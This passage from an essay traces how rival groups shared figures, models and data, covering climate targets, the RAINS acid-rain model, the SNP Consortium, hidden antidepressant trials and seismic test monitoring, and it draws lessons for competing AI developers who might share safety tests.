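Galison accepts that the concept of a trading zone doesn't always apply, even if every science is a mixture. If it applied to everything, it might explain nothing. A trading zone needs separate groups, each with skills, values and beliefs that tend to go together. Lord Kelvin was as much an experimenter as a theorist, so combining the two kinds of work didn't require him to trade with another group.

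Galison also describes three limits at which the trading zone turns into something else. In the first, an object stands alone, without rules for combining it with others, and is a boundary object like the specimens at Berkeley. In the second, one side dominates so completely that nothing from the weaker side gets into the exchange. He imagines a colonial laboratory that refuses all local materials, machinery and staff, though he doubts that domination is ever total. In the third, specialists use simplified talk among themselves, for example over lunch. An outsider can learn to speak it, an ability the sociologist Harry Collins calls *interactional expertise*. His example is someone who can discuss gravitational waves fluently with physicists but cannot do the mathematics or build the detectors.

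Collins, his fellow sociologist Robert Evans and the psychologist Michael Gorman later sorted trading zones by whether the parties cooperate or one coerces the other, and by whether they end up with one culture or remain different. In an *inter-language* zone, such as biochemistry, the parties cooperate and end up with one culture. In a *fractionated* zone, such as the Berkeley museum, they cooperate but stay different. In a *subversive* zone, the stronger side's culture replaces the weaker's, as would happen if Galison's colonial laboratory succeeded. In an *enforced* zone, one side coerces the other but they stay different, as when galley slaves row for a captain without adopting the captain's culture. A collaboration can move from one type to another.

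Competing AI developers would presumably want a fractionated zone, because they don't want to become one another and can't compel one another. If a government made them all run the same safety tests, it would be an enforced zone.

Interactional expertise can help hold a fractionated zone together, and the curve-counters relied on something like it. When the geometer Victor Batyrev gave a seminar to the physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, Candelas thinks nobody in the audience understood it. Katz later explained the ideas in terms that Candelas and de la Ossa could follow, and they changed the direction of the couple's work for years. Katz and Morrison had more than interactional expertise, since they were research mathematicians. But a translator cannot always satisfy both sides. Morrison removed some of the physical arguments from the string calculation to make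 it clearer to geometers, and warned that physicists might find his version less convincing.

### From colleagues to rivals

The people at the Radiation Laboratory worked for the same organisation and had a common enemy, so they had every reason to explain their work to one another. Schwinger and Tomonaga were on opposite sides of the war, and each worked with his own side's engineers. The title *Trading with the Enemy* is therefore a little misleading, at least for radar.

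The geometers and string theorists are a closer match for rival developers, because no government made them cooperate and neither group dominated the other. Some pride was also at stake. Candelas remembers mathematicians who would talk to a physicist only with the office door closed, in case it hurt their chances of tenure, although de la Ossa adds that only some people were like this. But a wrong count was useless to everyone. The Norwegians corrected theirs, and geometers gained a powerful new method.

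Nordmann (1999), in *Establishing Commensurability*, argues that Galison takes such motives for granted. In the eighteenth century, Benjamin Franklin believed in a single electrical fluid, of which a body could have too much or too little, while Robert Symmer believed in two opposite fluids. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg proposed that both camps write +E and −E, which committed nobody to either theory. Researchers could then continue their work without settling how many fluids there were, and the question eventually faded. Nordmann thinks scientists make this effort because they share an ideal of a unified, true account of nature. Galison might reply that the geometers and physicists had quite different ambitions. Still, both groups wanted the correct number, and a developer may not want it if its model looks unsafe.

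Two AI developers could disagree about a numerical result in the same way, such as a checkable prediction about a model's internals. Everyone had the equation of the quintic, but only the owner of a closed model could compute the figure, and the owner might be slow to look for an error that made the model seem safer. Even with an open model, one developer could wait for the other's answer and copy it. The two teams with the lists avoided that problem because they happened to announce their totals on the same day, but rival developers would have to arrange this.

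Rivals can share thin descriptions without giving away secrets. American military censors declassified almost all the electronic instruments from the wartime projects because they were confident that an instrument alone would not reveal its role in a radar set or a nuclear weapon. But the recipient may put an instrument to another use, and the same is true of a shared safety test. Radar engineers designed a memory tube to cancel the echoes of stationary objects, leaving only the moving plane. Computer builders later used it to store data, and particle physicists wanted it for locating particles. Nobody objected to these uses, but an AI developer might object if a competitor repurposed its test.

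Galison's closest case to a conflict of interest comes from Boyd Fuller's study of disputes over water in the Florida Everglades. Regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farmers had irreconcilable values, and some of the early meetings "exploded". They were eventually able to negotiate over a limited set of recommendations for managing the water without giving up their values. However, they all depended on the same wetland, and some were regulators. Galison says it would be valuable to know why some disputes move forward this way while others fail, but he leaves the question open.

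## How opposed governments used the same climate and pollution figures

Governments negotiating over pollution are in much the same position as the people who shared the Everglades. They all want clean air and a stable climate, but each would rather have the others pay. Even so, they have used shared figures for decades in talks on climate change and acid rain. The climate figures kept everyone talking but didn't settle who would cut emissions. The acid rain figures led to a treaty with a different limit for each country.

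### A range that hardly moved

*Climate sensitivity* is the warming that scientists expect from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, once the climate has settled. *2°C*, a history of the temperature target (Cointe, Ravon and Guérin, 2011), notes that Svante Arrhenius put climate sensitivity at 4 °C in 1910. Climate modellers later found it useful for comparing their models. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, based on two groups' models and an allowance for error.

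Van der Sluijs and colleagues (1998) pointed out in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* that this range stayed fixed for two decades while the science behind it changed. By 1990 the models being compared gave results from 1.9 to 5.2 °C, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists assess climate research for governments, still reported 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

The meaning of the range also changed. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* describes how a tool for comparing models became shorthand for how much warming to expect, and then a property of the planet that scientists could try to measure. In 1995, the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, made the range one of his main messages to the first conference of the parties to the UN climate treaty. Policymakers' interest gave scientists a new reason to estimate the number more precisely.

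Van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C an *anchoring device*. Modellers could rebuild their models, assessors could give governments a consistent message, and policymakers could plan, all without reopening the question of how much warming to expect. A reader of the early reports could not easily tell whether the range was the spread of the models' results or a judgement about the true value.

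The IPCC raised the lower end of the climate sensitivity range to 2 °C in 2007, then returned it to 1.5 °C in 2013. In 2021 it gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. The talks continued after each revision, perhaps because no country's obligations depended directly on the range.

Another figure, the rate for converting methane and other greenhouse gases into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide, did enter each country's accounts. In the late 1980s the United States in particular wanted a climate agreement to cover all greenhouse gases, which required such a rate. The IPCC's scientists published rates over three periods as "candidates for discussion". A tonne of methane counts for almost three times as much over 20 years as over 100, so the choice of period matters to a country with a lot of cattle. According to Lahn, the scientists meant to open a discussion, but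 policymakers quickly treated the rates as fact and used them to set emission limits and price carbon credits.

### The 2 °C target and the carbon budget

In the 1992 climate treaty, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define the word. Many of them eventually settled on 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, a number with no clear origin. Cointe and colleagues find it in 1970s work by the economist William Nordhaus, who used it as a convenient reference point for weighing costs and benefits. Around 1990, the researchers Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart used it to mark the danger threshold in a traffic-light scheme. The European Union adopted it in 1996.

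At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, governments justified the 2 °C target by citing "the scientific view". But the IPCC had never endorsed a limit, and it referred to 2 °C as a European Union proposal. Politicians and scientists could therefore each attribute the number to the other.

The European ministers had paired the 2 °C goal with keeping carbon dioxide below 550 parts per million. That concentration is about twice the pre-industrial level and would eventually bring 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming, the estimated range of climate sensitivity. The two goals were compatible only if sensitivity was near the bottom of that range or concentrations stayed well below 550. A government could support both without saying which it would give up if they conflicted.

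Before Copenhagen, negotiators had discussed a set of linked numbers, including greenhouse gas concentrations and emission cuts. They agreed only on 2 °C, which Cointe and colleagues call the vaguest and least directly binding option. Countries that considered 2 °C too dangerous asked for 1 or 1.5 °C instead, so they too used a global temperature limit. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments added 1.5 °C as a further ambition.

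The *carbon budget* is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before the world passes a given temperature. In *Changing climate change*, Lahn (2020) explains that such a total exists because of a coincidence. Each extra tonne in the air traps less heat than the one before, but the oceans also absorb less of each extra tonne as they warm. The two effects roughly cancel out, so a tonne adds about the same warming whenever somebody emits it. The scientists who wrote one IPCC chapter wanted something new and relevant to tell governments, and they gave the idea a prominent place in the 2013 report.

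In its 2014 synthesis report, the IPCC estimated that total emissions since 1870 had to stay below about 2,900 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2 °C. People had emitted about 1,900 billion tonnes by 2011, which left about 1,000 billion. A limit on total emissions implied that emissions must eventually fall to about zero, and governments wrote a version of that goal into the Paris Agreement. Activists used the limit to argue for leaving fossil fuels in the ground.

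The estimate of how much the world could still emit did not settle how to divide that amount among countries. If 1,000 billion tonnes remained, a country with 4% of the world's people and 15% of its emissions would get 40 billion tonnes if the total were divided by population, but 150 billion if it were divided by current emissions. If past emissions counted as well, a country that industrialised early might already have used up its share.

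The IPCC's 2007 report included a box, known as the "Bali Box", showing the emission cuts developed countries as a group would need to make to meet the 2 °C target, commonly given as 25 to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020. A fairly broad group of negotiators used these numbers as a common reference at that year's talks in Bali. The scientists who had produced the box then published an analysis that also put numbers on the effort of developing countries. Critics called the numbers unfair, and, as Lahn recounts, the box lost its authority in both the negotiations and the scientific literature.

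### Pollution figures across the Cold War divide

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur, which the wind can carry hundreds of kilometres before it falls and acidifies lakes and soils. Norway and Sweden received much of their sulphur from abroad and wanted other countries to cut their emissions. In the late 1970s they found an ally in the Soviet Union, which was looking for a topic for a high-level European conference. In 1979, 34 governments and the European Economic Community signed the resulting Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which contained no binding cuts.

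The dispute did not follow the Cold War divide. *Environmental Conflicts* (Hettelingh and Hordijk, 1986) reports that the resistance to an agreement came from West Germany and Britain rather than from Eastern Europe. But in the convention's anniversary history, *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), the Soviet negotiator Valentin Sokolovsky recalls that East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia also argued against firm commitments.

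To work out who was polluting whom, scientists needed to know how much sulphur came from each square on a map of Europe. The Soviet government refused to supply this, because a map of its emissions would show where its industry was. It offered instead to report its total emissions and the amount of sulphur crossing its western border. A centre in Moscow would calculate how pollution spread inside the Soviet Union and give a centre in Oslo the flow across each 150-kilometre stretch of the border, at least every six hours. Oslo would send back the same kind of figures for pollution blowing east.

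This gave the neighbours most of what they needed, since they cared about the sulphur that reached them, not which factory it came from. They also didn't have to rely entirely on Moscow's word. Soviet, Norwegian and American experts met in Oslo and concluded that they could compare the two centres' results, and by 1983 the monitoring network had 81 stations in 22 countries. The Moscow centre lacked computing power, and American export restrictions made it hard to buy a modern computer in the West. Sending one computer east took what Sliggers and Kakebeeke's contributors describe as serious multilateral diplomacy.

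In 1985, twenty-one countries agreed to the first binding cuts, promising to reduce their sulphur emissions "or their transboundary fluxes" by at least 30% between 1980 and 1993. The wording about fluxes was included for the Soviet Union. The Soviet government already planned to cut emissions in its European territory by at least 43%, mostly by switching from coal and oil to gas, so the promise required little extra effort. West Germany had changed its position after finding widespread damage in its own forests. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join.

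### How the RAINS model works

The 30% figure was easy to understand and check, but it had no direct connection to the damage. A tonne of sulphur does more harm if it lands on a Norwegian lake than if it falls into the sea. In 1983 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which was based near Vienna and had members from both blocs, began building a computer model that could account for this difference. The model was called RAINS, for Regional Acidification Information and Simulation.

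RAINS starts with the fuel that each country burns. From the sulphur in the fuel, it subtracts what stays in the ash and what pollution controls remove, which leaves the country's emissions. It then multiplies these emissions by a table of transport shares, which the Oslo centre derived from weather data. If *S*ₖ is the sulphur emitted by country *k*, and *a*ₖᵢ is the share of it that comes down in place *i*, the total deposited there is

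*D*ᵢ = Σₖ *a*ₖᵢ *S*ₖ

which means multiplying each country's emissions by its share for that place and adding up the results. In RAINS the places were squares on a map, but whole countries show the method more simply. These are the figures for Britain and Norway in 2000, in tonnes of sulphur, from a table that Sliggers and Kakebeeke reprint:

| Source | Total emitted | Fell on Norway | Fell on Britain |
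|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 582,500 | 13,300 (2.3%) | 131,000 (22.5%) |
| Norway | 13,100 | 3,700 (28%) | about 0 |

Britain and Norway together deposited 17,000 tonnes on Norway. Even if Norway had closed all its own sources, 13,300 tonnes would still have arrived from Britain, slightly more than Norway's total emissions. If both countries had cut their emissions by 30%, Britain's cut would have reduced the deposits on Norway by about 4,000 tonnes and Norway's by only 1,100.

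The next step is to compare the deposition with the *critical load*, the most that an ecosystem can take each year without likely long-term harm. Suppose Norway could safely absorb 7,000 tonnes from these two sources. The excess would be 10,000 tonnes, and removing 60% of it would mean reducing deposition by 6,000 tonnes. Britain would have to cut its emissions by 45% if Norway did nothing, and by 17% even if Norway eliminated its own.

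The best combination depends on what the cuts cost. Removing a tonne of emissions in Norway spares Norway 0.28 tonnes, while removing a tonne in Britain spares it only 0.023. If the only goal were to protect Norway, British cuts would be better value only if they cost less than about a twelfth as much per tonne as Norwegian ones. But British cuts would also protect Britain and its other neighbours. RAINS can account for all of this across 27 countries and find the cheapest set of cuts that meets a given environmental target.

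### Why governments accepted it

The RAINS model had support on both sides before the Cold War ended. In July 1989 the Dutch and Polish environment ministers wrote a joint foreword to Alcamo, Shaw and Hordijk (1991), *Science and Strategies in Europe*, calling RAINS "a credible tool for assisting in environmental policymaking". A Polish institute was one of the main collaborators on the project. East Germany had built parts of RAINS into its national model, and Hungary had used it as the starting point for its own. A task force under the convention recommended RAINS to all the parties.

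Governments also had some control over the inputs, because they submitted their own emissions figures and most of the data on critical loads. National experts could check the results. For the 1994 treaty, negotiators compared RAINS with two other models, one from Imperial College in London and one from the Stockholm Environment Institute's centre in York, so nobody had to rely on RAINS alone. When the three models disagreed, the modellers traced most of the difference to the input data, which they could correct without deciding whose model was better.

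RAINS had ties to governments with a stake in its results. Swedish, Norwegian and Dutch authorities, who all wanted deeper cuts, helped pay for the work that Alcamo and colleagues describe. The transport shares came from Oslo, the capital of one of the worst-affected countries. It probably helped that Britain, which had doubted the Scandinavian case from the start, had its own models and provided the task force's first chairman.

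Most of this evidence comes from people who built the model or took part in the talks, and they may overrate the model's importance. Governments had other reasons to agree by then. Forest damage had alarmed the public in several countries, and equipment for removing sulphur from power station smoke was affordable.

### From equal cuts to separate obligations

Talks on a new sulphur treaty began in 1990. Early calculations showed that no feasible set of cuts would bring every part of Europe below its critical load, so the governments needed a less ambitious goal. At first they invited each country to choose a target for its own territory. But a country that chose a strict target could impose large costs on its neighbours, and some countries never chose one, so the negotiators dropped the idea in 1992.

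The negotiators instead adopted a Norwegian suggestion to reduce the excess over the critical load by the same percentage everywhere. They settled on 60% and took one of the RAINS scenarios as the starting point for the final bargaining. Like the flat 30% cut, this rule was the same for every country, but it led to a different obligation for each. Britain and Poland had both stayed out of the flat-rate treaty, but in the 1994 Oslo protocol Britain accepted a cut of 80% from 1980 levels by 2010 and Poland accepted one of 66%.

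Sliggers and Kakebeeke's contributors put the saving at several billion euros a year, compared with equal percentage cuts that would protect ecosystems to the same degree. But the cheapest solution for Europe isn't necessarily fair. Cuts tended to be cheaper in the south and east, so a model that minimises the total cost could assign larger cuts to the poorer countries there. This is a good reason to treat the model's answer as a starting point for bargaining.

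RAINS clearly affected the text of the treaty, but its effect on air pollution is harder to judge. Emissions fell sharply in the 1990s, partly because industry collapsed in Eastern Europe. Governments used the model to set binding limits only after the Cold War had ended. During the Cold War, East and West exchanged figures on pollution crossing their borders, worked on the model together and agreed on a flat cut in emissions. Governments later extended the RAINS approach to other pollutants, and IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution (LRTAP)* lists a 1999 protocol and its 2012 revision among the results.

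### Hiding uncertainty and postponing conflict

Critics think a stable figure can do harm by making people seem to agree when they don't. *Anchor Management*, Oliver Geden's review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of a book by Christopher Shaw, describes Shaw's argument that a single danger limit hides conflicts of interest between countries. A temperature tolerable for a rich inland country may be disastrous for a low-lying island. Geden adds that global targets have so far been "a substitute for appropriate action".

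Scientific disagreement can go unseen in the same way. *Scientific Consensus-Seeking* cites an argument by Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) that the IPCC's search for consensus on sea-level rise drew attention away from the full range of uncertainty. Van der Sluijs, who had studied the fixed range for climate sensitivity, argued more broadly with other co-authors (2010) that the consensus approach gave too little exposure to scientific and political dissent, and that this politicised climate science.

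A common defense of vague figures is that there might have been no talks without them. Cointe and colleagues compare the 2 °C target to a rappelling rope because it gave negotiators something to hold while they worked on everything else. The history of acid rain partly supports this defense. The 1979 convention disappointed the Nordic countries, but when West Germany became worried about its forests in 1982, the monitoring stations were running and the governments were already meeting. Binding cuts followed within three years.

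Postponement worked there because one of the main opponents discovered that it was a victim too. Postponing action on climate change does more harm. At about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the 1,000 billion tonnes left in the carbon budget in 2011 would last only 25 years. Geden estimated that the pledges governments brought to Paris would probably lead to 3 or 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. The reply explains why the target was useful to negotiators, but it doesn't show that the delay did more good than harm.

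A shared figure seems to help most when the parties can turn it into obligations for each of them and none of them owns the model behind it. The Bali Box shows that calculating each party's share is not enough, because scientists worked out the developing countries' share before those countries had accepted a rule for sharing. In the acid rain talks, governments agreed on the rule first and could check the arithmetic with their own data and sometimes their own models. IIASA, an early example of what scholars call a boundary organisation, maintained the model for all of them.

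So far, capability scores for AI models are more like the 2 °C target, since rival developers may all quote them but have no common rule for what each must do at a given score. The Soviet border figures may be a more useful precedent for developers who want to keep their models' internals secret. Such a developer could report its model's effects on the outside world and say little about how the model works inside. Its rivals would then need an equivalent of the monitoring stations to measure those effects for themselves.

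## How competing medical researchers and drug companies pooled tools and data

In the 1980s, laboratories in many fields took up a new theory of cancer along with the techniques for studying it, as the sociologist Joan Fujimura described in her 1992 essay *Crafting Science*. These laboratories shared more than the governments in the acid rain talks, which could use the RAINS model without changing how their own scientists worked.

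According to the theory, normal cells contain genes that help control growth, and damage can turn one into an *oncogene*, a gene that drives cancer. The theory was loose enough to interest researchers with very different problems. Virologists recognised relatives of genes they had found in tumour viruses, while evolutionary biologists could ask why such dangerous genes had survived. The techniques were methods for cutting, copying and reading DNA. By the early 1980s a laboratory could learn them from a manual and buy most of the materials from a supplier, so a researcher could switch to oncogenes without inventing anything. Fujimura called the combination of theory and techniques a *standardised package*.

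A package leaves its users less freedom than a boundary object does. At the Berkeley museum, collectors followed Grinnell's methods without needing his theory. The cancer researchers adopted theory and methods together, so a result from one laboratory meant much the same in another, and claims about oncogenes could become accepted facts. Fujimura thought boundary objects were good for bringing groups together but poor for establishing facts, because each group can keep using the object in its own way.

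The historian Ilana Löwy defended vague concepts in an essay of the same year, *The Strength of Loose Concepts*. Her example was immunology, where researchers spoke of the body telling "self" from "non-self". Nobody could define the self precisely, but laboratory biologists and doctors could both connect it to their own work, and Löwy argued that the imprecision helped them form an alliance.

If Fujimura is right, lasting agreement should develop among groups that share tools, while groups that share only a vocabulary will keep misunderstanding one another. If Löwy is right, an alliance should be widest while its central term is undefined, and insisting on a strict definition too early will drive members away. Both can be true at different stages. The 2 °C target brought almost every government into the same discussion, but producing a number for each country required a model as specific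 as RAINS. Among AI developers, "safety" is a loose concept in Löwy's sense, and a released interpretability tool with instructions for using it is closer to Fujimura's package.

Drug companies are more direct rivals than cancer laboratories, which competed for grants and credit but could share a technique without making it less valuable to themselves.

### A map that no drug company wanted another to own

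Human DNA has about three billion letters, and any two people have the same letter at about 99.9% of the positions. Morgan (2003), in *New Paradigms in Industry*, points out that this leaves three million differences. A *single nucleotide polymorphism*, or SNP, is a position where one letter varies from person to person. With a good map of SNPs, researchers could look for letters that are more common in people with diabetes, or in people who react badly to a drug.

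In July 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced that it would invest up to $45 million in Genset, a small Paris company, to build two private SNP databases and patent whatever looked valuable. By 1999, according to The Independent, Genset was asking between £30 million and £60 million for rights to its patents on two genetic traits linked to prostate cancer. Other drug companies had reason to worry that to develop a drug they might have to buy licences for many SNPs from many owners, any of whom could refuse.

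The industry had faced a similar situation earlier with short fragments of genes. By early 1994, one start-up had filed patents on 9,900 sequences and another claimed to have filed on 40,000 more (Sturdy, 2025, *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*). SmithKline Beecham paid $125 million for exclusive access to one of these collections. Merck instead paid university researchers to find the same kind of fragments and publish them. Since a patent requires something new, nobody could patent a sequence that Merck's researchers had already published. They had released more than 800,000 by 1998 (Merges, 2004, *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain*). Merges calls this a "property-preempting investment", in which a company spends money to ensure that nobody, including itself, will own something.

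In April 1999 ten companies did the same for SNPs: AstraZeneca, Bayer, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Glaxo Wellcome, Hoechst Marion Roussel, Hoffmann-La Roche, Novartis, Pfizer, Searle and SmithKline Beecham. In a summary for American health officials, the SNP Consortium (1999) put its two-year budget at $44 million, with $3 million to come from each company and $14 million from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. The consortium aimed to find 300,000 SNPs and place at least 150,000 of them on the map. IBM, Motorola and Amersham Pharmacia Biotech joined later.

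The consortium easily beat its target. Morgan, who represented the Wellcome Trust, puts the number of mapped SNPs at 1.25 million in one place and close to 1.5 million in another, and Merges counts 1.8 million posted in all. Glaxo had estimated that making its own map of 150,000 SNPs would cost $250 million, or nearly $1,700 per SNP. If the consortium mapped 1.25 million, it paid about $35 per SNP.

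That comparison makes the consortium look better than it should, because the consortium mapped most of its SNPs by matching them against the draft human genome, which governments and charities had paid for. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project and SNP Consortium Announce Collaboration* (2000), a release from the US government's genome institute, attributes the faster pace to the growth in public sequence data. But even if the consortium had only met its original target, each mapped SNP would have cost about $290, less than a fifth of Glaxo's figure.

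### The consortium's rules

Consortium members and the laboratories that found the SNPs saw each batch at the same time as the public. The consortium withheld each SNP until it was mapped, because an outsider might have used an unmapped one to support its own patent. In the meantime, the consortium filed provisional patent applications to establish the date of discovery, but never let any of them become patents. According to Morgan, public release also helped with American competition law, which can penalise companies that share information only among themselves.

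The members didn't do the sequencing either. The consortium was a non-profit company with its own chief executive. It hired three academic centres to find SNPs, a fourth to help map them and a fifth to run the database. A sequencing centre that missed its quarterly targets could lose work to the others. The consortium aimed for 95% accuracy, and in a pilot study it cut the share of false SNPs from about 15% to 5%.

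This arrangement dealt with the companies' differing views as well as their competing interests. Before the launch, Allen Roses, who ran genetics research at Glaxo, said the companies would be very unlikely to accept one another's maps as valid and needed one "whose accuracy we all agree upon", according to a press report reproduced in GRAIN's *2013 patent maps on human genes*. *Genomics in the public domain* reports that members also hoped regulators would more readily approve genetic tests based on public markers, which anyone could challenge.

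Since the map was free to all, a company could also let the others pay for it. Merck was not a member, although its research strategist Alan Williamson had led the discussion of a public SNP collection on a government advisory council, but it could use the map on the same terms as Pfizer, which was. The consortium overcame this problem partly because $3 million was a small sum for a large drug company and gave each member a say in what the map would look like. Russo writes in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* that the charity's money also helped to entice the ten companies to join.

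Sturdy argues that the large companies published DNA data to protect their position in the industry by stopping smaller biotechnology companies from gaining power over them, and warns against seeing any of this as public spirit. SmithKline Beecham had bought exclusive access to gene fragments in 1993, and Bristol-Myers Squibb was reportedly preparing a private SNP project in 1997. Both joined the consortium in 1999.

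SNPs were an *upstream* good for the drug companies, which needed them to make the products they competed to sell, but for Genset they were the product itself. Merges describes the same asymmetry in software. IBM invested a billion dollars in the free operating system Linux in 2001 because it mainly sold other things that ran on an operating system, whereas Microsoft's chief asset was Windows. Whether something is upstream of competition therefore depends on the company's business. Two AI developers might willingly pool a safety test that a third company relies on selling.

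### When sharing pays

A company does better with a pool than without one if what it gains from the pool exceeds the advantage it gives up. For company *i*, this is

*G*ᵢ > *A*ᵢ

where *G*ᵢ is the money and trouble that the pool saves the company, after subtracting its contribution, and *A*ᵢ is what the company would have earned from having the thing when its rivals did not.

Suppose that one company has nearly finished its own map and another has barely started. These figures are invented, in millions of dollars:

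| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of finishing a map alone | 40 | 200 |
| Contribution to the pool | 20 | 20 |
| Gain from the pool (*G*) | 20 | 180 |
| Advantage given up (*A*) | 100 | 0 |

The follower wants to share and the leader refuses, even though sharing would make the two better off by 100 in total. If the follower paid the leader 90, the leader would get 110 in return for an advantage worth 100, and the follower would still be ahead by 90. But the follower will want to examine the leader's map before paying that much, and after examining it, the follower may not need to buy it.

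An outside threat can also change the leader's mind. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a third company patents the important SNPs first. The leader would then lose its advantage and have to pay 150 for licences. If the pool would prevent this, the leader should share when

20 + 150*p* > 100(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above 0.32. At a probability of 0.2, the leader compares a gain of 50 with an advantage of 80 and stays out. At 0.5 it compares 95 with 50 and joins.

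Genset and its competitors seem to have had roughly this effect on the drug companies. Merges quotes the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who explains that many companies would have preferred that nobody owned gene fragments, but each had to file for patents in case somebody else succeeded. Publishing the data removed everyone's incentive to file.

A company that is behind in a patent race can sometimes weaken the leader's advantage without the leader's consent. Merges describes research on races in which the trailing company publishes enough of its results to make the leader's invention legally obvious, so the leader can no longer patent it. This works only against an advantage that depends on a patent. Closed AI developers protect their models' weights mainly by secrecy, and their competitors don't have those weights to publish.

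An AI developer whose test for dangerous capabilities is much better than anyone else's has more to lose by pooling it than developers whose tests are equally good. The prospect of regulation after a competitor's accident might lead it to share the test anyway, much as the threat of Genset's patents seems to have led the drug companies to cooperate.

### Antidepressant trials that went missing

No member sold the SNP map, so none had a reason to leave out an awkward SNP. But the company that pays for a drug trial usually sells the drug. Doctors read about trials in journal articles, which have a fairly standard form, with sections for methods and results, but a company can still choose which trials to write up.

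Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, could measure the effect of such choices because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a separate record of the trials. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register the trials it will rely on with the FDA and state beforehand how it will collect and analyse the data. It later submits the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians check the analysis. Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial.

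| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found 51 trials, and 48 of them (94%) seemed to favour the drug. The FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) to be favourable. Only 3 of the 36 unfavourable or unclear trials were published as such.

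The 11 recast trials show how an article can mislead without any false data. In each trial, the drug had failed on the *primary outcome*, the measure the company had named in advance as the main test, but the article highlighted a different result that looked better. Two of the articles reported the failure less prominently, and nine left it out.

Turner and colleagues also compared the size of the benefit, measured as the difference between patients' average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the spread among patients. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's records, so the journals overstated it by about a third. The drugs worked better than a placebo on average, but less well than doctors had been led to think.

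The distortion also varied by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a later analysis of the same data, notes that every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) had appeared in a journal, while 67% of bupropion trials had not. A doctor comparing the two drugs from the journals would have seen the full record for only fluoxetine. Competing AI developers who fill in the same system card could create the same problem if each decides which test results to include.

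Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had turned them down. Journals tend to prefer striking results, but this cannot easily explain why articles about failed trials highlighted a different outcome from the one the company had given the FDA.

### Trial registration

The proposed remedy was to give the public part of what the FDA already had. In *trial registration*, researchers enter a trial and its primary outcome in a public database before the trial starts. Anyone can then see that a trial took place even if no article appears, and can check whether an article reports the outcome the researchers originally chose. By early 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*, 12 journals had agreed to accept only trials registered in advance. A 2007 US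 law required registration of most drug trials after the earliest stage. It also required many sponsors to post their results, normally within a year of finishing the trial.

Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Of the 15 trials without a positive result, 7 were reported in journals in agreement with the FDA, compared with 3 of 36 for the older drugs. The journals still overstated the average benefit, at 0.29 compared with 0.24 in the FDA's data, but the gap had halved. Four drugs are a small sample, and registration may not be the only cause of the improvement, since companies had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden trials.

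Compliance with the law is patchy. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 on 4,209 trials whose results were due on the US government's register. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of the trials on time and for 64% overall. Missing results are now easy to see, which helps, but someone still has to look for them and be able to act.

Drug companies gave the FDA fuller records of their trials than they gave journals about the same trials, because the FDA could refuse to approve a drug. AI developers could copy the rest of the arrangement by registering their safety tests before running them and giving an outside body all the results. A company might accept this if it stood to benefit or if a government required it.

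## How nuclear rivals checked each other without exposing secrets

The United States and the Soviet Union had no regulator like the FDA above them. Each could only ask the other to show that it was keeping to a limit on nuclear tests, and neither wanted to reveal much about its weapons. They first monitored each other's tests with the instruments that seismologists use to study earthquakes.

### Practising on earthquakes

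Instruments in other countries can record the waves that an underground explosion sends through rock. In September 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission carried out Rainier, the first underground nuclear test that kept all its radioactive products below the surface. The commission announced that the signals had travelled no more than 400 kilometres. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) explains that even this figure was doubtful, because the same recording contained many other signals of about the same size.

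In 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and discussed a network of up to 170 listening posts for detecting nuclear tests, which was never built. It would have failed to identify about a tenth of the earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (5,000 tons of TNT), and inspectors would have had to look into those. The Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year and the Americans about 100. Each estimate suited the side that made it, since the Soviet government wanted few inspectors on its soil.

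The later effort began when two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings of experts would never achieve anything. In July 1976 the disarmament committee in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from the United States, the Soviet Union, both Germanys and other countries. The group was to design a worldwide system for detecting and identifying seismic events, and it worked under a series of limited mandates until 1996.

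The Group of Scientific Experts divided the data into two levels. For Level I, each station reported a few measurements of every signal, such as arrival time and size, by telex over the weather services' network. Level II was the full recording, a far larger file that a station sent only when somebody asked about a particular event. In the first global test, in 1984, the stations exchanged mainly Level I data. In the second, in 1991, they exchanged both levels, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. The group's own report lists Chinese experts among its contributors by 1991.

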